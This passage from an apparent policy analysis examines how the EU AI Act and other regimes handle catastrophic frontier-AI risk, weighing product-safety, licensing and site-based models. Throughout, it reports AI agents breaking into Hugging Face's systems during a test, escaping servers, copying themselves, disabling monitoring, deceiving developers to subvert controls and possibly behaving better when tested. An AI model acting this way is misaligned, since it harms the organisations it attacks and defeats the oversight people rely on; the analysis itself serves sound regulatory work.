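One of the "other laws", the Digital Services Act, has since become more relevant, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under it on 31 August 2026. According to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, OpenAI then had four months to prepare for extra duties. It must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, undergo an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to internal data. Article 55 of the AI Act requires neither an audit nor access for researchers, so in these respects EU law will be stricter about the chatbot than about the model behind it.

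In 2025 CDT argued that the Digital Services Act would rarely reach AI developers, because its heavier duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has since been designated under the Act, so the argument no longer covers it, though it still applies to most other uses of frontier models. Companies that build on OpenAI's models do not inherit ChatGPT's status, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*.

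| Case | Digital Services Act | AI Act's systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misleads many users about an election | Applies | Apply if the model enables large-scale manipulation |
| A novice asks ChatGPT for help with a pathogen | Probably applies, as a risk to public health or security | Apply |
| The novice uses the same model through a small company's app | The designation does not extend to the app | Apply |
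| An agent escapes from the developer's servers before release | Does not apply | Disputed |

The AI Act's overlap with the Digital Services Act could weaken its rules on catastrophic risk. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform or search engine counts as meeting the corresponding AI Act duties if the service follows the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI might cite this recital to do less under Article 55. The Commission could easily answer that argument for loss of control, because the Digital Services Act deals with what a service does to its users and to society, not with whether a model can break out of a test. The answer is less clear for help with weapons, because both laws mention public health and security. An assessment under the Digital Services Act might also be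 a poor substitute for one under the AI Act. CDT cites an early analysis that found platforms had focused on what users posted and neglected the design of their own services.

Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, would make the Digital Services Act the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to rights, elections and minors. The AI Act would cover how developers build and train models. She wants the Commission's two enforcement teams to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. For ChatGPT, that would let the AI Office spend more time on weapons and loss of control. The office would still have to deal with discrimination itself when a frontier model reaches people only through hundreds of smaller products.

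## Can the Commission enforce the duties?

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the general-purpose chapter on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Article 88 gives these powers to the Commission alone and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities, which inspect products such as presses and toys, can only ask the Commission to act.

### From a letter to a recall

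If the Commission suspected that a chatbot gives more help with pathogens than its developer reported, it would probably begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents the developer drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to check compliance, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

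The next step is an evaluation, in which officials test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes access through an API (a connection that lets outside software query the model) or by other means, including the source code. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and it can evaluate a model only if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The second ground lets officials test a frontier model without first finding the developer's documents inadequate.

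The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and its qualified alerts can lead to an evaluation as well as a designation. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out these evaluations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began.

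Beyond these steps, the Commission can require changes. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page states that it "may request" measures, but a developer that ignores the request can be fined, so in practice these are orders. There are three kinds:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about it;
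- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The first kind does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If the developer in the example had never tested its model for biological risks, the Commission could fine it for breaking Article 55, but could not order specific safeguards until it had evaluated the model. It could, however, order the developer to withdraw the model without an evaluation if this was "necessary and appropriate". If the developer had published the model's weights, even a recall could not retrieve the copies others had downloaded.

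The Commission can also settle a case by making the developer's commitments binding and taking no further action. The developer can offer these commitments during talks with the AI Office, for instance to restrict the biology functions to vetted laboratories. Many cases will probably end this way, because both sides avoid a lawsuit.

### What a fine could cost

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is therefore €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

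For any company above that level, the maximum equals about 11 days' revenue. Suppose the €20 billion company could earn an extra €200 million a month from a new model, and proper safety testing would delay the release by four months. Skipping the tests would bring in €800 million, more than the largest possible fine. Actual fines will often be lower, since the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and what commitments the company made under the Code.

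If a fifth of the company's turnover comes from the EU, two months without European sales would cost it about €670 million, more than the fine. The power to withdraw a model from the market is therefore the stronger threat, as long as companies believe the Commission would use it.

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation, even if the company's model is safe (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It seems to be using this power gradually. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and only then does the company risk a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

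If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the Commission cannot yet fine its provider for breaching Article 55, because the grace period for those models lasts until August 2027.

### From August to December

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

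Much of this first round concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, whom she did not name. The Commission left out others because it had already been in close contact with them. It asked the developers:

- how they protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor the AI itself can steal a model;
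- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These questions were sensible for both catastrophic risks, but the companies provide the answers, and a company's good description of its security system is not evidence that the system works.

In early October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October). The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk lists further questions in a November newsletter, though it is unclear whether they belonged to a new round. The Commission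 asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its powers, with no known evaluation, order or fine.

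### Forty people and a panel

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. In late September the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to Uuk's summary.

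The 36 staff are in what Stan calls the evaluation unit, while the 40 are in the whole safety unit. These may be the same unit at different times, or one may be part of the other, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice. The total of 140 is a poor guide to enforcement capacity because the AI Office also works on innovation and other policy.

If the Code's drafters were right that only 5 to 15 companies need its safety chapter, the unit's forty people amount to roughly three to eight per company. That is enough to read Model Reports closely and ask probing questions, but not to repeat a 160-person uplift study for every major release or to search records on the scale of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic screened after its own incidents.

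The skills of the safety unit's staff matter as much as their number. Virkkunen said that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity specialists can help investigate agents that break into networks, but judging whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen requires biologists. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) notes that public authorities compete with private companies for AI experts, and that the Commission plans to use the Scientific Panel and specialised safety firms to fill the gap. The firms could supply expertise quickly, but some may also want to work for the developers they are testing, so the Commission would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

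The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI companies can report possible breaches. Gathering information this way takes fewer resources, and a report from an engineer who knows that a test was dropped could be more useful than hundreds of pages of documents.

### Critics in Parliament, and an open letter

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Commission officials told reporters in late July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. If the officials are right, the reporting system worked better than Benifei suggested. Even so, the Commission knew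 only what the companies had noticed and chosen to tell it, and Anthropic did not find its fourth incident until August.

Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. In August he had already mentioned the AI Office's "lack of capacities", but recommended avoiding "niche concerns" and following the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe warned against devoting all the enforcement resources to cyberattacks and loss of control. The office has so few staff that a serious investigation of one kind of risk will delay work on another.

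The open letter of November 2026 called on the EU to verify what companies declare about themselves. It also asked the Commission to follow up its own requests with what Uuk calls "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. The signatories argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems. They also wanted the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

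The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly to the letter, but it had already answered such criticism in general terms. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said the Act was "fully enforced". "Fully enforceable" would have been more accurate, because the Commission had only sent some letters by then.

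### Which weaknesses come from product-safety law?

Some of the difficulty comes from the product-safety method. Developers do not need approval before release, so the Commission usually has to act when people are already using the model. Its powers also depend on which models are on the EU market. In September, according to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which versions of the models involved were available in the EU.

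Reliance on the developer's documents is another inherited weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office sees companies' results but not the judgements behind them, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Suppose two companies report that their testers failed to get past a model's safeguards. One stopped after three days because the release date was close, and the other after six weeks because its testers had run out of ideas. The results look the same, but the second deserves much more trust. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The Commission could already ask about many of them under Article 91, but disclosure alone would not show whether a company had described its choices honestly.

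Some of the procedure also comes from the 2019 regulation on market surveillance. A recital reproduced by Springlex gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of that regulation where the Act has no rules of its own. Article 18 normally requires authorities to give a company at least ten working days to respond before they impose a measure, but they can skip this step in urgent cases.

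Ordinary product-safety law is stronger in one respect, though. The same 2019 regulation lets national inspectors enter a manufacturer's premises unannounced and buy samples under a false identity. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission no right to enter a frontier developer's offices and examine its logs. Lawmakers created this weakness by departing from product-safety law, and they could fix it by copying more of that law. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going much further, by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

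Verification is lacking mostly because the AI Office is short of money and skills. Article 92 already lets the office test models and look at source code, so meeting the open letter's main request depends far more on a larger budget and more specialists than on an amendment. A law designed for catastrophic risk would have the same problem if the same 40 people enforced it.

The Commission's political will to enforce the duties is harder to measure. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission enforced its rules on digital markets. Stan also reports a US threat of tariffs. These pressures would affect any European law that restricted American companies, whatever its design.

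The Commission could have begun an evaluation in August, since Article 92 does not require it to send letters first. Its slow start may reflect caution or a shortage of staff, but it also had a legal reason to be careful. The incidents happened during tests, which the Act partly exempts, and a company could challenge a hasty decision in court. This legal uncertainty arises because the Act applies mainly when a product reaches the market.

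### Days against months

Agents can do a great deal before a regulator reads the first report. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that OpenAI's models spent roughly four days inside Hugging Face's systems and took more than 17,600 automated actions, about three a minute. The source is weak, so these figures may be wrong, but even a much slower attack would be over before the Commission could finish an ordinary investigation.

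If a similar break-in happened now, the developer would have five days under the Code to send a first report after learning of its model's involvement. The Commission could then order safeguards after about ten weeks in total, if it allowed two weeks for answers to its questions, one week to consult the AI Board, four weeks for an evaluation and two weeks for the developer to respond. A fine would take far longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later.

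The Commission could move much faster in an emergency, because it can order a withdrawal without an evaluation and skip the ten-day wait. The US government ordered Mythos and Fable 5 offline three days after Fable 5's release, which shows that a government can act this quickly if it wants to. But the Commission has little practice at doing so. Stan reports that before August it had spent months just trying to get access to Mythos.

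Even an immediate withdrawal order might not stop a loss of control, because it takes a model off the market, while the dangerous copies could be running inside the company or on computers that its engineers cannot find. In the first hours, probably only the developer and the owners of the affected computers could do anything. The Commission's powers are therefore most useful before an incident, for example if officials test a company's containment and make it fix any flaws.

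Speed matters less for some kinds of weapons misuse. A group trying to grow a pathogen may spend months on failed cultures and repeated questions to an AI model. If the developer noticed the misuse in the first month and reported it, the Commission could still make other companies restrict similar help before the group succeeded. But near misses like this have no reporting deadline of their own, so the warning might come too late.

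## What would a law designed for catastrophic AI risk look like?

Three American states have passed laws written from the start to address catastrophic risk from frontier AI. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act followed that December. New York's governor signed a renegotiated version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). All three states used the same template, so the laws differ in only a few places, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

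US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill", which is probably this one.

The table compares these four designs with the EU's regime, meaning the AI Act and its Code of Practice together.

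| | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Most capable models on the EU market; presumed above 10^25 training operations | Training above 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | As California, for models developed or running in New York | As California | Training above 10^26 operations |
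| Definition of catastrophe | "Systemic risk", without a figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | As California | As California | None; a list of "adverse AI incidents" |
| Internal use | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Who decides a model is safe enough | Developer, though the Commission can object | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, after government tests |
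| Outside checks | Evaluators test models under the Code, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Government testing |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York | No deadline |
| Sanctions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As New York | At least $1 million a day; no release without taking part in tests |

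### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out:

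- it gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore puts both weapons misuse and loss of control into binding law, whereas the EU names them only in a recital and a voluntary code. It also doesn't depend on how a model compares with the best models available at the time, so a developer in California could not argue that help with pathogens no longer counts because cheaper models now offer it too.

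The definition also has gaps. If an escaped model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court might treat the thefts as 600 incidents instead of one. A gradual loss of control would be even harder to fit into the definition. The list omits large-scale manipulation, one of the EU Code's four compulsory risks. The law also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. That is reasonable for a textbook passage, but the exclusion should not cover a chatbot's explanation of why a particular lab culture keeps dying, since no textbook contains that answer.

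More importantly, the figures describe only how bad an event would be. The law does not specify how likely the event has to be before the risk is "material". A company that puts the chance of a 60-death accident at 1 in 2,000 a year cannot tell from SB 53 whether it may go ahead. The definition establishes which dangers the company has to consider, but SB 53, like EU law, leaves open the harder question of how much risk is acceptable.

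The compute threshold may be a bigger weakness than the definition. All four American texts set it at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure. If Anthropic's figures for its training runs include training after the initial run, which the state laws count, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under those laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of "frontier model" every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The federal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve.

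### Internal use, by name

The state laws are much clearer than the AI Act on internal deployment. Clause 22757.12(a)(10) of SB 53 requires a large developer's published safety framework to cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", expressly including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This requirement covers an agent that only the company's own engineers use, regardless of whether the agent counts as having reached the market.

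The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, normally every three months. If a company kept a model for its own research and that model disabled monitoring, the company would therefore have to tell the state something about it, even though it would have no obligations to the AI Office under the narrow reading of the AI Act.

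But the office receives summaries, not test results. A California developer can also choose another "reasonable" schedule, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the regulator to agree to it. Kwon and Casper add that a developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but none of the laws defines "extensively".

The three states count very few events as a "critical safety incident", so their reporting rules are less strict than they look. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours for a first report, compared with up to 15 days under the EU's Code. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts, but by then it is too late for a warning. The EU's Code requires a report within five days if the weights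 are stolen or a model copies itself to an outside system, even if nobody has been hurt.

The state laws do cover one kind of near miss. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might qualify, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception. But a regulator would have to show that the episode met the risk threshold and that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since an escape without deception might not be reportable.

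### Who decides, and who checks

None of the state laws sets a standard for when a model is safe enough. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds it uses, but it chooses those thresholds itself.

California's law was written for catastrophic risk, but EU law, which grew out of product safety, is stricter about the risk thresholds companies set for themselves. The company in the earlier example accepts any model that less than triples a novice's success with dangerous laboratory work. California could fine the company for breaking that commitment or making a misleading statement about it, but could not object that the threshold is far too lax. The EU's AI Office could object, because the Code requires a signatory's criteria to be "appropriate".

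The state laws do more for openness than the EU's Code. A developer must publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. Outside researchers could therefore compare companies' biology thresholds, a comparison the Code does not guarantee they can make. SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against employees working on safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

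The legislature wrote in the law's findings that it intends "to create more transparency", and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

California and New York both considered stricter rules than they enacted. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that required yearly outside audits from 2030, though it also set a higher threshold for catastrophe, at 100 people. The final law does not require audits. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and meant that assessments of internal use would no longer be public. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports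 that the final version of New York's bill also dropped audits, along with protection for whistleblowers, and lowered the fines.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, but the EU's maximum for that developer would be about $600 million. State regulators also can't order a model off the market under these laws.

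The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* tries to fix this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and describes any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

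An audit of compliance with a developer's own safety framework would catch a company that promised six weeks of testing and stopped after three days. But it wouldn't show whether the model is safe, because a company that fully complied with a weak framework would get a clean report.

The California and New York laws were designed for catastrophic risk, but they are not strict. They cover the right dangers and include internal use, but they rely on the developer's own judgement about as much as EU law does, and their penalties are far smaller. These weaknesses came more from bargaining in Sacramento and Albany than from any flaw in designing a law around catastrophe. European lawmakers would face similar pressure if they started again.

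### A federal test that nobody has to pass

The federal bill would instead have the government do the testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up an evaluation programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers and could use classified methods.

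This would work well for the risk of weapons misuse. Unlike the AI Office, the department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so its staff may know things about building a weapon that no AI company could safely learn.

The bill bars developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the programme, but it does not require the model to do well in it. Even if the department reported that a chatbot reliably guides novices through making a nerve agent, the company could still lawfully release it. The government would at least know about the danger, and might have other powers to act.

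The bill's enforcement seems to reach models that are not released outside the company, although Kwon and Casper conclude that it would not. The fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to a developer that fails to take part, and "developer" includes anyone who takes steps to start a large training run for commercial use. The department would still have to learn that the model exists, because the bill does not require developers to register models.

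The bill lists "adverse AI incidents" rather than defining catastrophe. One of these incidents is loss of control, defined so broadly that it would include a chatbot answering in English after a user asked for French. This breadth matters less in a programme for gathering data than it would in a law that punished each incident. The bill is best seen as a way to find out what a stricter law should contain. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, covering certification and licensing.

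In September 2026, other senators were working on a tougher bill. Their draft would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Two days after these reports, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups asked for binding government safety standards, independent audits of models before internal as well as external deployment, and for states to keep the right to go further.

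### Approval before release, as for medicines

Older laws on dangerous technology also leave much of the work to companies. Drug makers pay for their own trials, and operators of nuclear plants and chemical works write their own safety analyses. The difference is that these companies need an outside authority to accept their evidence, or the authority can stop the activity if the evidence is poor.

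A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU first needs permission from national authorities to test it on people. Testing usually starts with a few dozen volunteers and expands to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the results to the European Medicines Agency, whose experts have up to 210 days to weigh the benefits against the risks, not counting time the company takes to answer questions. The Commission makes the final decision. If the evidence does not adequately show that the medicine is safe and effective, the company cannot sell it.

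For AI, an approval system would work best against weapons misuse. An authority could have its own testers try to draw out the dangerous knowledge, and refuse any model that exceeded a common limit on how much it could help someone build a weapon. Approval makes the most sense before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A medicines regulator that misses a rare side effect can still withdraw the drug once patients start to report it.

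Approval is a much worse fit for loss of control, because it requires a test that can show safety. Suppose a model carries out 100 million tasks a year, and the authority wants good evidence that it would escape no more than once a decade, or once per billion tasks. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need about 3 billion tests without an escape, roughly six times the number of transcripts that Anthropic screened after its own incidents. Running that many tests may be feasible, but the result would mean little if the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

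The requirement in medicines law to get permission before trials begin would help with loss of control. An authority could require developers to show that a test environment is secure before they let a highly capable agent attack simulated networks in it. Engineers can check the security of a test environment more reliably than they can check a model's goals. The AI Act exempts most of the testing stage.

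If open models trail closed ones by about six months, a 210-day approval review would also last longer than that lag. By the time the authority approved a closed model with strong safeguards, people might already be able to download an open one with the same abilities. Delaying closed releases might lengthen the lag if open developers depend on copying the answers of released closed models, but a European approval system would still have to deal with weights that a foreign company had published without seeking approval.

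Weighing total benefits against total risks is also easier to defend for medicines than for frontier AI. A cancer patient who takes a dangerous drug stands to gain from it, unlike most victims of an engineered epidemic.

### Licensing the developer, as in nuclear power

In the United States, nobody may build or run a nuclear power station without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Traditionally, the company needs one permit to build the plant and another to operate it. The regulator reviews the plant's design and the company's finances, technical competence and protection against sabotage. The people at the controls need personal licences. The regulator can order changes or a shutdown at any time.

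A licensing law for AI would require developers to get a licence before starting a large training run. The conditions might include secure storage for model weights, background checks on staff with access to them, complete logs of what agents do, and a named person with the authority to stop the run. This would handle loss of control better than approval before release, because the duties would already apply while the company was using a new model internally. It would also make models harder to steal. The regulator could inspect whether the logging and security measures worked, so it would not need a test that proves a model safe.

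The number of licensees would be manageable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

Licensing depends on the authority being able to find anyone who operates without a licence. This is easier with nuclear technology because reactors are large and weapons-grade uranium is very difficult to make. A data centre big enough for a frontier training run is also hard to hide, but the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, so smaller data centres would soon be enough. Uranium enrichment has never become cheaper that fast. A licensing system would control the first companies to reach a dangerous capability and allow a few years to prepare for the rest.

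Nuclear regulators can also draw on a mature science of accidents. The American regulator aims for severe core damage no more than once per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Worldwide, five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The estimates behind such targets were too optimistic, but not by a factor of a hundred, whereas an estimate of the odds of an AI-assisted epidemic could easily be that far off.

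A licence is weak if the authority cannot refuse applicants on safety grounds, though it can look much like a strong one. Under New York's law, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule from January 2027. But the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law provides for refusing it because a company is careless. A strict system that allowed refusals on safety grounds would also tend to protect companies that already have licences, because compliance costs weigh most on newcomers.

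### Duties that attach to a site

The EU has its own model for a law on industrial catastrophe. In 1976 a reaction overheated at a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso and released a cloud of dioxin, a highly toxic, unintended by-product. The directives that followed are named after the town, and the current one is Directive 2012/18/EU. Its legal basis is the EU's power to protect the environment, so it does not depend on a product being sold.

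A site's duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance it holds. For chlorine, the basic duties begin at 10 tonnes and the stricter ones at 25. The operator must notify the authorities before starting and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. Above the higher threshold, it must also write a safety report showing that it has identified the ways an accident could happen and taken the necessary measures. It needs an emergency plan for the site, and the local authorities need one for the surrounding area. Inspectors normally visit these sites every year. If the operator's precautions are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the site from operating.

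Two of the directive's rules would carry over well to AI. The first counts substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control, even when the site does not normally hold them. A similar rule for AI would cover abilities that a model might plausibly gain during training, before anyone had confirmed them. The directive also requires authorities to identify neighbouring sites where one accident could set off another, and to make sure the operators share information. An AI version might require developers to agree on emergency contacts and procedures with cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face, which would be the first to see an escaped agent's activity.

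Of the three older regulatory models, this one deals most directly with loss of control. An AI company would fall under the law once it ran a sufficiently capable model on its computers, even if it never sold access. It would have to explain how it contains its agents to inspectors, who could visit to check. The AI Office already reads similar explanations in Model Reports, but those are due when a model reaches the market, and the office has no right to enter a laboratory.

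The chemical-plant model is of little use against weapons misuse once an AI product is released. Chlorine mainly endangers people near the tank, but a chatbot's users may be anywhere, so inspecting the data centre would reveal little about who is asking for help with a pathogen. Inspectors could make sure that the company monitors for such requests and protects its model weights from theft, but they could do nothing about weights the company has published.

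Seveso rules also depend on the operator to foresee possible accidents. In 2001 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse covered by the directive, killing about 30 people. The factory's safety studies did not cover an explosion in the warehouse where it happened. An AI developer writing a safety report would have far less experience than a fertiliser company, and a model could escape in a way that none of its engineers had thought of.

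The other obstacle is that a strict site-based law in the EU would cover only computers located there, and a company could avoid it by moving its riskiest work elsewhere. A chemical site that could poison a European town is usually in Europe, where inspectors can reach it. But most frontier developers train and test their models in the United States, and an agent that escaped from a data centre in Texas could attack a hospital in Lyon within minutes. The market trigger that the AI Act took from product-safety law at least gives the EU leverage over foreign companies that want to sell there.

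## Is it better to adapt the EU law or to press for a separate one?

The EU's leverage over foreign developers comes from a law that is already in force. Anyone who wants stronger protection against catastrophe has to decide whether to build on that law or start again. There are three main proposals:

- The EU could strengthen the AI Act, either by changing its text or by using powers that the Act already gives the Commission.
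- Other countries could copy the chapter on general-purpose models and the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and leave out the rest of the Act.
- Lawmakers, in the EU or elsewhere, could write a separate law on catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer in California uses an unreleased model for its own research, and the model starts disabling the software that monitors it. An amended AI Act could require the developer to report this to the AI Office if the developer also sells frontier models in Europe. If another country copied the Act's present chapter word for word, people there would also dispute whether the law covers such a model. A separate law could impose duties from the start of training, but a European one would still need some way to make a company in California comply.

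The proposals are compatible in principle, since the EU could amend its law while Canada copied part of it. But lawmakers have limited time, and work on a new law could give governments an excuse to suspend the old one.

### What the present text allows

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t building* (CEPS, 2026) makes the most direct argument for keeping the AI Act. It concludes that Europe does not need a new law because the Act's text already covers most of the problem. The Act's duties are binding, and they apply to foreign companies and to open-source models that pose systemic risk. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about its provider (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*).

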